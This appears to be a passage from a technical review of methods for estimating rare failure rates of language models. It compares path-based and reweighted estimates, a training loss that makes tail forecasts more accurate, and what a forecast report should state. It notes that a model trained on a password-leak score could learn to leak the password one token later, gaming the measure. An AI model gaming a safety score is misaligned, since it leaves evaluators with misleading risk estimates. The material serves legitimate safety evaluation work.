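In their main example, a failure is code that compares two secret values in a way that could leak them. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed. The safer model lies 5.5 steps away, so if the slope is 1.5, its estimated failure rate is $0.12\,e^{-8.25}$, or about 3 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of three.

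In 41 tests with versions of Qwen3-8B writing short pieces of code, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Reichherzer and colleagues also used importance sampling to reweight the same answers. Which estimate was better depended on whether the less safe model produced the same failures as the safer one. The table shows five of the 12 tests on longer pieces of code.

| Share of the target's failures that also appeared in the less safe model | True rate | Path estimate / true rate | Reweighted estimate / true rate |
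|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 72 in 10,000 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

An evaluator would not know the values in the first column, because Reichherzer and colleagues calculated them from the failures they had counted directly. The two estimates come from the same answers, and a large gap between them can serve as a warning.

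A mixture can make the path estimate too low for the same reason that it bends a tail across inputs. The path reveals only failures that the safety training made rarer. Suppose the safer model also has a second kind of failure, which occurs once in 10,000 answers at every value of α. It would appear 0.1 times on average among 1,024 answers at α*, so the fit would almost certainly miss it. The estimate would still be about 3 in 100,000, but the true rate would be 13 in 100,000.

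Both studies estimate risk for given prompts. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to a whole automated search for harmful answers, which would extend it to the inputs the search produces. Neither method generates new kinds of prompts, though either may turn up an unexpected kind of harmful answer.

### Training a model so that its tail is easier to forecast

Most of these methods work by causing failures. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this could be dangerous for severe failures, even during an evaluation. They propose changing the model instead, so that the tail line gives an accurate forecast from ordinary test inputs.

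At each training step, they split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They fit the tail line to the first and compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the second. The training loss is

$$\sum_j w_j\left(\hat Q(n_j)-Y_j\right)^2,$$

where $Y_j$ is the j-th highest deployment score, $n_j$ is about N/j, and the weights $w_j$ give each factor of ten in deployment size equal importance. A second term penalizes changes to the model's normal behavior.

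Training on this loss alone can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run on the password task, which used the same split at every step, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore let a score influence the training only when doing so would lower that score. Changes that lower one score can still raise another, so they also measured the risk directly.

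Training with the new loss reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords, and by 14 in a second test, where an agent had to avoid traps in a grid. Without squaring, the error fell by factors of about 8 and 4. Training directly for lower risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6 on the password task, but by 15 on the grid. The grid result therefore gives little reason to prefer the new loss, although a simple correction fitted to past forecasts raised its factor there to 52, compared with 26 for direct training.

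The password model also changed a great deal. Its highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum offer a second version for developers who want to leave the model almost unchanged. It stops scores from rising above their original values and limits how much the spread of the highest scores can change. This version reduced the squared error by factors of 4.4 on a harder password task and 3.2 on real prompts marked as toxic. On the password task, it changed the model's word choices on ordinary prompts one-twelfth as much as the main version did.

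Training on a score can make it a less reliable measure. The password score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password one word later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of three models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token. Neither trained model leaked it, so by the 3/M rule their leak rates on those prompts are below about 0.04%. The forecasts also improved for five other fitting methods that the training had not used. But their first attempts on toxic prompts made the models' replies collapse, because the penalty on changes to normal behavior was applied to the wrong token. A developer should therefore keep some measurements out of training and use them only to check the result.

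The training improves forecasts across inputs. It can also remove the error from a rare mechanism by lowering that mechanism's scores, but only if it has examples of the mechanism. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and new grids, but only with kinds of prompt and trap that the training had included. A mechanism nobody has proposed would be missing from the training sets as well as the evaluation set.

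### What a forecast report should state

A forecast report should define the score, its scale and the level that counts as a failure, so that readers can judge the forecast. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying a measured failure rate by the number of queries, and does this for three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers that should have been refusals, and the broadest also adds gibberish. For a given number of queries, a definition that doubles the measured rate also doubles the forecast.

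The table illustrates the numerical entries with a draft report for the earlier mixture with 100,000 inputs. In this mixture, one input in 100 comes from a rarer mechanism that the evaluator has not recognized.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold and k | Threshold 4.8, top 1,000 scores, exponential fit |
| Forecast | One-in-ten-million score of 18.9 ± 0.5 |
| Forecast with other thresholds | 17.0 from the top 10,000 scores, 23.5 from the top 100, 28 from the top 10 |
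| Mechanisms sampled, with weights | One random sample of all traffic; no class scored separately |
| Largest share of an unseen mechanism | 3 in 100,000, or up to 300 of ten million inputs, with unknown scores |
| Largest deployment covered | 100,000 inputs |

The third row shows that the forecasts differ by far more than the stated error, so the second row should not be used on its own. Even at one in 100,000, the forecasts range from 12 to 17. Until the evaluator has found out why they differ, she should give no number beyond the size of her evaluation set. The report should also give the forecast on both the logit and ψ scales.

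If she later recognizes the rarer mechanism and scores it separately, the fourth row should give its weight, the source of that weight and the number of inputs scored. Inputs found by search or splitting belong in this row only if she can estimate how often users send them. Otherwise she can list them as known failures, without a rate.

Even when the fits agree, the evaluator has to choose how far to extrapolate. Published tests on language models extended the tail line by a factor of less than 1,000, so with 10,000 evaluation inputs, a limit of ten million deployment inputs would be near the edge of what those tests covered. For a larger deployment, the report should state the limit and give no forecast.
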